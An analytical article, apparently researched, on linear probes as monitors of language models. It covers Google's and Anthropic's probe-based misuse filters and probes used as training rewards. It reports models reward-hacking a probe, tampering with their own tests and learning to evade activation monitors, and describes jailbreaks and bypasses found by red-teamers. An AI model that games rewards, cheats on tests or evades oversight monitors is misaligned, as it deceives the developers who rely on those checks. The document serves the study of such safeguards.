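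So the 5 failures in the forum report don't rule out that those models used the information, and the 17 successes don't establish that the models needed it. Refitting a probe after ablation takes little compute and would help interpret both results. But removing the information completely can delete most of a small layer. On a bracket-matching task, removing 100 random directions out of 128 also did serious damage.

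A direction can combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They compared features important to both the probe and the model's output with features important only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. On held-out statements, the shared and probe-only figures were much closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Some gap was likely from the start, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly by how strongly the output's gradient responded to them.

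The parts of a probe that the model doesn't use may not be worth keeping. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with large effects on later layers, steering improved substantially and the probes detected their concepts almost as well as before.

### Probes that track the wording of a prompt

Another 2026 forum report describes a probe for *monitoring awareness*, meaning whether a model believes it is being watched. The probe's AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.50 when the author deleted a single tag from the prompts. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference, and ablating the probe's direction did not remove the associated behaviour. The author concluded that the probe read the prompt's wording and not the model's internal state.

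The deletion test can't establish that by itself. The tag was the model's only evidence of whether anyone was monitoring it, so without the tag, even a perfect probe for a genuine belief would fall to 0.50. The failed ablation is better evidence, although a second copy of the information could also explain it. A more informative test would express the same fact in different words, or keep the wording and change what it implies. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a general version of this test, in which the same probe has to give the right answer on deliberately altered inputs without being retrained.

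*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports such a test on Llama-3.1-8B. Standard evaluation-awareness probes are trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, which differ in format as well as purpose. One such probe classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests, but also 94.5% of real user requests rewritten in a benchmark format. It missed every test prompt written in a conversational style.

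Training the probe on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced its error on rewritten requests to 7.2%, and it caught every conversational test prompt. The probe may still not be detecting evaluation awareness. All the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, which also supplied other examples for training, so the probe could have learned to recognise the dataset.

Wording also affects comparisons between models. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrapped the same tasks in 36 combinations of phrases announcing a test or real use, and fitted a direction to each combination. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from different wordings averaged only 0.37.

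Differences between four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in probe scores. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, so a researcher who tried only one wording could report that awareness rises with size or that it falls. Deception probes have a similar weakness, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the choice of training prompt.

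### Causal features as predictors under shift

If a probe fails because it relies on incidental features, one that relies on features the model uses should stay more accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly on five tasks, first on familiar prompts and then after ten prompt changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

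For each task, they started from a known or partial account of how the model solves it. In indirect object identification, for example, the model has to work out whether the answer is the first or the second name. They then searched the residual stream for a subspace that carries this *causal variable*. A subspace qualified if patching it from one prompt into another changed the answer as the account predicted.

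The table compares probes of the same kind fitted to three sets of features: the causal variable, the last token of the prompt (a common default) and background features outside the causal variable. It gives each probe's AUROC for predicting correct answers after six of the ten changes.

| Task | Change | Background | Last token | Causal variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking price ranges | Currency format | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
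| Indirect object | Language of the names | 0.541 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Indirect object | Reworded sentences | 0.749 | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Recalling facts | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.837 | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompts | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.828 |

Over all ten changes, the averages were 0.68 for background features, 0.71 for the last token and 0.78 for the causal variable. The causal variable beat the last token on six changes and tied on four. On the familiar prompts, the two had tied on four of the five tasks, so most of the advantage would not have shown up in ordinary validation. However, background features did best on reworded indirect-object sentences.

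*Counterfactual simulation* did better still. It takes the causal variable's value from a new prompt, patches it into several prompts the model is known to answer correctly, and checks how often the output changes as it should. If the value has the right effect in those prompts, the model probably computed it correctly in the new one. It was the best method on eight of the ten changes, with an AUROC of 0.997 when the names were in another language. But it needs several patched runs for every new prompt, so it loses most of a probe's speed.

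Some subspaces in early layers had large causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. The method also requires an existing explanation of how the model does the task. Nobody has such an explanation for strategic deception, so the results support looking for causal features in deception probes but don't show that anyone can yet find them.

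### When prediction is enough

Arguably, a gate only needs to predict harm, whether or not the model uses the features the probe reads. Similarly, a doctor can use extra heartbeats to identify patients at risk, despite the result of CAST. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could detect a medical model's errors, but steering along the probe's direction didn't correct them. The paper proposes using the signal to decide when the model should decline to answer, which requires only prediction.

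This reply is right as long as new inputs resemble the ones used to measure the probe's error rates and nobody is trying to lower the probe's score. For example, a company that filters a stable stream of documents can rely on measured error rates without knowing why the probe works. Causal evidence can't replace those error rates, since some probes steered well but predicted poorly.

The first condition can fail without any attacker. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a probe-based lie detector on two Llama models. Most of the deceptive responses came from models instructed to deceive. For responses that were deceptive without such an instruction, which a company would most want to detect, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72. These responses made up only 9% of the deceptive responses for the smaller model and 4% for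 the larger, so they barely affected the overall AUROCs.

The second condition fails when users reword requests to get past a gate, or when developers train a model to lower the probe's score. An attacker can evade a probe that relies on benchmark formatting by changing only the format of the request. But if the probe relies on something the model needs to produce the harmful answer, removing that signal should also make the answer worse.

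This gives causal features an advantage against an opponent, but redundancy limits it. In Jiang's example, a model that uses the first copy of $y$ would pass the ablation test. Further training could then switch the model to the second copy and erase the first, so the probe would lose its signal even though the model's behaviour stayed the same.

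## Probes as misuse filters at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic both use probes to filter traffic. The prompts keep changing and some users are attackers, so the companies can't count on either of the conditions under which prediction alone is enough. Each company described its system in a January 2026 paper. Google's probes screen requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model could check every conversation instead, but one about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost.

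### Google's task and test data

In the Gemini paper, Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that score the user's prompt, not the model's response. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Someone who asks how a famous data breach happened is probably a student or a security engineer, but the question uses many of the same words as a request for help with an attack.

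The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that gradually turn into attacks. The researchers measured nine error rates on prompts that differed in some way from the training data. Four were false positive rates on short ordinary prompts, long ordinary prompts, harmless security questions and harmless security conversations. The other five were miss rates on short attacks, attacks inside long prompts, conversations that turn into attacks, known jailbreaks and new attacks adapted to get past a monitor.

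The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe design from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas switching from a simple linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

### Averages and maximums over a long prompt

A probe gives every token a score, and a *pooling* rule combines these into one score for the prompt. The simplest rule is the average. If $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and the prompt has $n$ tokens, the score is

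$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b.$$

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 8 each, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average score above 0. If the prompt also contains 100 ordinary tokens, the average is 3.5 and the probe flags it. If it instead contains 900,000 ordinary tokens of code, the average is −0.999, and the harmful tokens would have to score more than 9,000 each to trigger the probe. Google's long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

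An *attention probe* takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count for more, but a long enough prompt can still dilute a harmful request. If each token of the request has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request accounts for 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 2% in the long one.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution because extra tokens can't lower a maximum, but they can raise it, which makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scores high enough to trigger the probe, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering it, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

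The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of those averages:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. A harmful passage then counts for the same in a long prompt as in a short one, and a single stray token usually isn't enough to trigger the probe.

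The table gives error rates in percent for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request. The last column is a weighted average of all nine error rates.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
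| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

Averaging made the linear probe nearly useless on long prompts, though this was hard to predict from its performance on short ones. The ordinary attention probe also failed. Kramár and colleagues write that its weighting causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised none and missed 87.88% of attacks.

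The selected probe's miss rate of 3.03% on long-context attacks probably means it missed 7 of 231, since almost all the published miss rates for these attacks are multiples of 1/231. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the processors training the probe, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. A better pooling rule achieved almost the same result using only short training prompts.

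Kramár and colleagues also ran an automated search over about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best ones. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at the maximum rule for pooling on its own. The final design had a test error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. The gains on test data were smaller than those during the search, because the search had partly rewarded lucky random starting points.

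Another way to avoid pooling is to append a short instruction after the user's message and take the activations there. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an instruction describing the classification task helps probes on unfamiliar inputs, and tests which part of the instruction is responsible.

### How the weights shape the ranking

If $e_i$ is the error rate on test set $i$, the test error is

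$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and conversations. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of these questions, and that rate might be less acceptable to security engineers.

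The published test errors don't follow from the stated weights. Recalculating them from the nine error rates reproduces the published figures only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's test error would be more than 4%.

The choice of weights changes the ranking. In the published results, the averaged linear probe beats the one that uses the highest moving average, even though it misses nearly every long-context attack and 70% of known jailbreaks. The moving-average probe ranks lower mainly because it flags so many long ordinary prompts, and each percentage point of these false positives has a weight of 50. With a weight of 5 on missed attacks, the moving-average probe would win by 8.5% to 12.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop from second place overall to fourth.

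Flash ranks first with either weight, although the paper states in one place that a probe outperforms all the language models. The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. In an alternative analysis that cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth, the selected probe beat Flash, by 0.88% to 1.32%. But the new weights also raised the threshold, and the probe then missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%.

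### Adaptive attacks

Every classifier missed some of the attacks adapted to get past it. Kramár and colleagues counted an adapted attack as a miss only if a judge model also rated the response harmful, so rewording a request until it was harmless didn't count. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.87% and Flash 20.65%. Another probe missed only 3.94%, but it also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts.

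Results on known jailbreaks were a poor guide to results on adapted attacks. The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash, but it missed about twice as many adapted attacks as Flash.

### Seventy thousand false alarms

Suppose that only 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and that the selected probe has the same error rates as on short prompts, 0.7% for false positives and 8.58% for misses.

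| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | about 70,000 |
| Let through | 9 | about 9,929,900 |

Only one flag in 770 is correct. For half of flags to be correct at the same miss rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

In this example, Google's weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms, even though they give false alarms more weight. Summed over the test sets, false alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 100, and missed attacks have a weight of 10 if each set counts for 2. These weights apply to rates, and a one-point rise in the false positive rate affects 100,000 people, while a one-point rise in the miss rate lets through one more attack.

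A second classifier can remove many of the 70,000 false alarms. If Flash checked every flagged exchange and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would confirm about 84 of the 91 attacks and 0.3% of the false alarms, or 210. About 29% of the remaining flags would then be attacks.

It is too optimistic to assume that the two stages make errors independently, because the harmless exchanges that trigger the probe are probably the ones that most resemble attacks. Flash flagged 14.09% of harmless security questions. If it flagged the same share of the harmless exchanges that trigger the probe, about 9,900 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 1% of the final flags would be justified. To predict how well a cascade will work, a company has to test the second stage on cases that the first stage has flagged, because the two stages' separate error rates aren't enough.

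The second classifier never receives the nine attacks that the probe let through, and it can add new mistakes, such as the seven attacks that Flash wrongly clears in this example. This kind of cascade can catch more attacks than the probe alone only if it uses a lower probe threshold, which sends more exchanges to the second stage.

### Google's two thresholds

Google's cascade sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. If $s$ is the probe's score, the rule is

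$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1, \\ \text{let the language model decide} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2, \\ \text{block} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

This saves more compute than checking every flag, but a harmless prompt with a very high score gets no second opinion.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a policy that sends every prompt to the language model, then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of the score range. Allowing the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts without a check adds an error of

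$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^{\text{allow}} - \ell_i^{\text{LLM}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{allow}}$ is the weighted loss from allowing prompt $i$ and $\ell_i^{\text{LLM}}$ is the loss from the language model's decision. A similar sum $R(k)$ gives the added error from blocking the $k$ highest-scoring prompts. The two ends don't affect each other, so the algorithm can keep choosing whichever handover adds the least error for each language-model call it saves.

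The cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong. Sending more prompts to Flash would have made the results worse.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars for most of the cascades overlap and the researchers traced the trade-off between compute and error on the test data itself. They give two figures for how often the lowest-error version uses Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Either figure means Flash handles only a small share of prompts, so the saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

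Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. But the error rates they report come from test sets, so those rates don't measure how often the deployed probes flag real users.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked prompts and responses separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers later exploited the separation between the two checks, so Cunningham and colleagues trained an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates each response in the context of its prompt. This made the system harder to break but required 50% more compute than the separate classifiers.

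Their production system, Constitutional Classifiers++, recovers that compute with a probe. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude generates the response. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score combines the raw scores, or logits, of both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

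Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the classifier's logit is −4, a probe logit of 3 gives a final score of −0.15 and the exchange passes, but a probe logit of 4 gives 0.40 and the system blocks it. A very confident false alarm from the probe can therefore block an exchange even when the classifier scores it as harmless.

The probe has to classify a response before it is complete, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's prediction towards 50% throughout the shared beginning, because half of the examples that start this way are labeled "harmful".

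Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they average the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed logit $\bar z_t$ at token $t$. Second, they weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe considers the text at that point:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the ordinary classification loss for a prediction at token $t$. If the smoothed logit is −5 at a harmless token and 2 at a harmful one, the harmful token has about 1,100 times the weight. The probe can then score the harmless beginning as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, the same rule gives the most weight to the probe's worst false alarm, which matters because a single high score can stop the response.

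The probe uses activations from every layer and adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

They compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the system, setting each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe alone, making it almost as robust as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than the classifiers'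 scores did with each other.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because attackers have less control over a model's activations than over its output. Google's results are a reason for caution, since the selected probe missed twice as many adapted attacks as Flash did. These results don't refute Anthropic's argument, because the two systems cover different subjects and use different training methods. But an advantage on attacks collected earlier isn't strong evidence that probes are harder to fool.

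Those tests also cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so they don't cover the problem Google found at 900,000. In operation, Anthropic's probe smooths its scores with a moving average and escalates the exchange if the average passes the threshold at any point. In Google's tests, a linear probe with a similar rule caught nearly all the long-context attacks but also flagged 13.55% of long ordinary prompts. Anthropic's training method directly penalises isolated peaks in the score, which may prevent these false positives, but the published results don't report very long exchanges separately.

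### Shadow deployment and compute

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a *shadow deployment* on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, 10 million exchanges would produce about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags. If only 100 of those exchanges were harmful, at most 2% of the flags could be correct, despite the very low flag rate.

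The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, although Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Nobody labelled the exchanges, so the shadow deployment can't measure how many harmful ones the system missed. If harmful exchanges are as rare as in the example, the false positive rate must still be close to 0.05%.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% to about 0.05% for the production system. That is slightly more than the two systems that preceded it, although they guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, and an earlier cascade of two language models refused 0.036%. Their own version of the original system refused 0.073%, well below the 0.38% that Anthropic uses as its baseline.

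The new system used about 40 times less compute than running the exchange classifier on everything. The probe accounts for roughly a factor of 8, measured against the earlier cascade of two language models. That cascade had already reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, with more than half of the reduction coming from an updated classifier and more efficient software. According to Anthropic, the new system adds about 1% to Claude Opus 4's compute.

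### Red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues also paid outsiders to attack the system, a practice known as *red-teaming*. Participants tried to find a single strategy that would make Claude answer eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it made Claude answer more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
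|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no strategy worked on all eight questions. This is good evidence that the system takes considerable effort to break, but weak evidence that the probe made it more robust than its predecessors. If the production system were only as robust as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Some of the questions and the reward rules also changed between tests.

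Whether a universal jailbreak is found depends on who looks for one. Participants in the reward programme also found none against the cascade of two language models, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Level 2 evidence

By the standard for surrogate endpoints, Google's tests provide level 2 evidence because they show that the probe's score predicts a label across individual prompts. Even that rating is generous, since the label records a judgement about the text rather than actual harm.

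Red-teaming is closer to a clinical trial, since the researchers change the safeguard and measure what attackers can obtain. But a detailed answer is itself a surrogate for harm, because most people who obtain one will not build a weapon. For level 1 evidence, researchers would have to test many versions of a safeguard and show that those with better scores on labelled exchanges also led to less harm. Four systems that guarded three Claude models are far too few for this, and neither company has measured real-world harm.

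### Later Claude models

Anthropic has since extended the design to cybersecurity. SC Media reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, used a probe followed by a classifier to block cyberattacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, because attackers and defenders can use the same skills.

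A reported bypass soon led to US export controls on the model. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier that blocked the bypass in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique, and Google's results show that a low miss rate on known jailbreaks can be a poor predictor of the miss rate on new ones.

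The most detailed later account is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. In Fable 5.1, the probe escalates anything related to cybersecurity, and a classifier then decides whether to block it, partly based on the probe's result. On most interfaces, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests, so after a false alarm the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

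The card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and the full system did about as well as possible on a test set of harmful exchanges. It doesn't give a miss rate for the probe alone, which is needed to estimate how many attacks never reach the classifier.

Another of the card's tests measures how the system handles searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic sampled exchanges that its own monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample leaves out any attacks those probes missed. If the screening probe tends to miss the same attacks, the test will overestimate how much it catches, as in the cancer-scan example.

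External testers provide a more independent check, but they test the probe, the classifier and the model together. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained a working exploit by also using a less capable model. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot directly detect that a user is combining answers from two models. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing company, obtained useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

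Anthropic kept the cybersecurity and biology safeguards in its next release in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In biology, the false positive rate depended mainly on what Anthropic decided to block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it considered the potential harm catastrophic, even though it knew that many legitimate users would be affected. In August it reduced these blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

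Anthropic called the original blocks on legitimate biology questions false positives, even though it had intended to block nearly the whole subject. Its September system card uses the term only for requests that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, most of the blocked biology questions would have counted as correctly blocked, and the company could lower its false positive rate by forbidding more subjects.

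## Using a probe as a training reward

Google's and Anthropic's filters score a model's activations without changing the model. A developer can also train the model to get better scores, so that it produces less of whatever the probe detects. The probe is harder to rely on in this case, because training makes the model's activations and outputs differ from those on which the developer measured the probe's accuracy.

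In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Goodhart pressure* is selection or training that favours good scores on a proxy, which can make the proxy a less reliable measure of its target.

### How a score comes apart from its target

The mildest problem is that the best score in a large group is partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this *regressional* Goodhart and gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a probe scores 100 answers, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will average about 3.5, but the true quality of that answer will average only about 1.8, because half of the variance in scores comes from error. Choosing by score still helps, since a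 random answer has an average quality of 0 and the answer chosen by a perfect probe would average only about 2.5.

Selection does more damage when a few errors are very large. Suppose one answer in a thousand also contains an odd phrase that adds 20 to its score. Among 100 answers, the phrase usually doesn't occur, and the winner's average quality is about 1.6. Among 10,000, about ten answers contain the phrase, the winner is almost always one of them, and its average quality drops to about 1.1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives the general pattern. With normal errors, hard selection raises quality less than it raises the score. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores.

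In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation produces cases outside the range in which the proxy tracked the target. Suppose a developer fits a truthfulness probe on answers with at most three expressions of doubt, and within that range, answers with more doubt have fewer errors. Training on the probe's score could produce a model that hedges every sentence, and nobody has tested whether the score still tracks truthfulness in such answers.

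*Causal* Goodhart changes whatever produces the score without changing the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to favour length, and training then yields longer answers that are no more informative. (In the surrogate paradox, the target actually gets worse.)

Training against an activation monitor can also teach a model to escape it, as Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026).

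### The rise and fall of the true reward

Most of the quantitative evidence concerns *reward models*, which predict the responses people would prefer. Developers then train a language model to score well on those predictions. In the 2022 paper, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a larger reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people, so they could follow the true reward while training raised the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward fitted

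$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data.

The gain peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e \cdot d^*$, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The proxy score keeps improving past both points, so a developer who tracks only that score gets no warning of either.

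*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should train, given the number of human comparisons the proxy is based on. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves to models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

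A probe is in effect a small reward model attached to an inner layer, so it is reasonable to expect a similar rise and fall. How well the probe predicts labels before it is used as a reward is little help in locating the peak. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 ICML talk, makes a similar point about surrogate metrics in general.

### From choosing a model to differentiating through the probe

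A developer can apply a probe at several strengths, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. *Choosing among finished models.* Picking the best of eight models by their probe scores conveys at most three bits of information, however good or bad the probe is.
2. *Filtering data.* The developer removes training examples that the probe flags. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company used this method on a model that had started complying with harmful requests it used to refuse. Retraining without the flagged examples significantly reduced the problem.
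3. *Rewarding outputs.* The model writes responses, the probe scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of responses, the model can discover what the probe favours.
4. *Differentiating through the probe.* Training follows the gradient of the score with respect to the model's own activations.

The last two differ in what the gradient contains. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the update for a response $y$ with score $s(y)$ is

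$$s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. The score is only a multiplier. It makes some texts more likely than others, but contains no instruction to write the same text with different activations. Differentiating through the probe adds the term $\nabla_\theta s(h_\theta)$, where $h_\theta$ stands for the activations, and training can then improve the score while the text stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues prove that the first kind of update puts no direct pressure on the activations. Indirect pressure remains, and *No, detached linear probes won't save us* objects that a model's internal representations are as much a part of its policy as the text it writes.

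Weaker pressure can also have a weaker effect. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of a model's training prompts and then tried to keep the model from learning them. Subtracting a trait's internal score from the reward worked fairly consistently, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread through a whole response.

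In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried one probe at several of these strengths. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. Their linear probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

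They then used the same probe as the reward. After 100 steps, the average probe score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. A second run from an earlier checkpoint ended at 17% accuracy. This is a clear case of causal Goodhart. In the model's original answers, stock phrases such as "step by step" tended to accompany correct arithmetic. After the second run, every answer contained at least three of seven such markers, compared with 15% of answers from a model trained on the exact check. The markers' correlation with correctness had dropped from 0.32 to 0.03.

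Yeung and Ramaswamy blame the collapse on the policy's "gradient access" to the probe, but the probe's score was used as an ordinary reward, so no gradient passed through the probe. The collapse happened despite this and despite the probe's near-perfect AUROC. Multiplying the probe's score by the exact check prevented the collapse, but a developer who has an exact check has little need for the probe.

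A probe can make a better training reward than a more accurate monitor. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a coding task in which the model could tamper with its own tests. A penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy stopped the cheating in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. The probe worked better than a monitor with 90% accuracy.

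### Features as Rewards

The most developed use of probes as rewards comes from Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking claims properly takes a strong model with web search, which is too expensive to repeat throughout reinforcement learning. The researchers instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro label a set of claims and corrections once, then trained probes to reproduce its labels.

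The system works as follows:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question, and a probe marks the parts that make checkable claims.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If the estimate is high enough, a separate prompt asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
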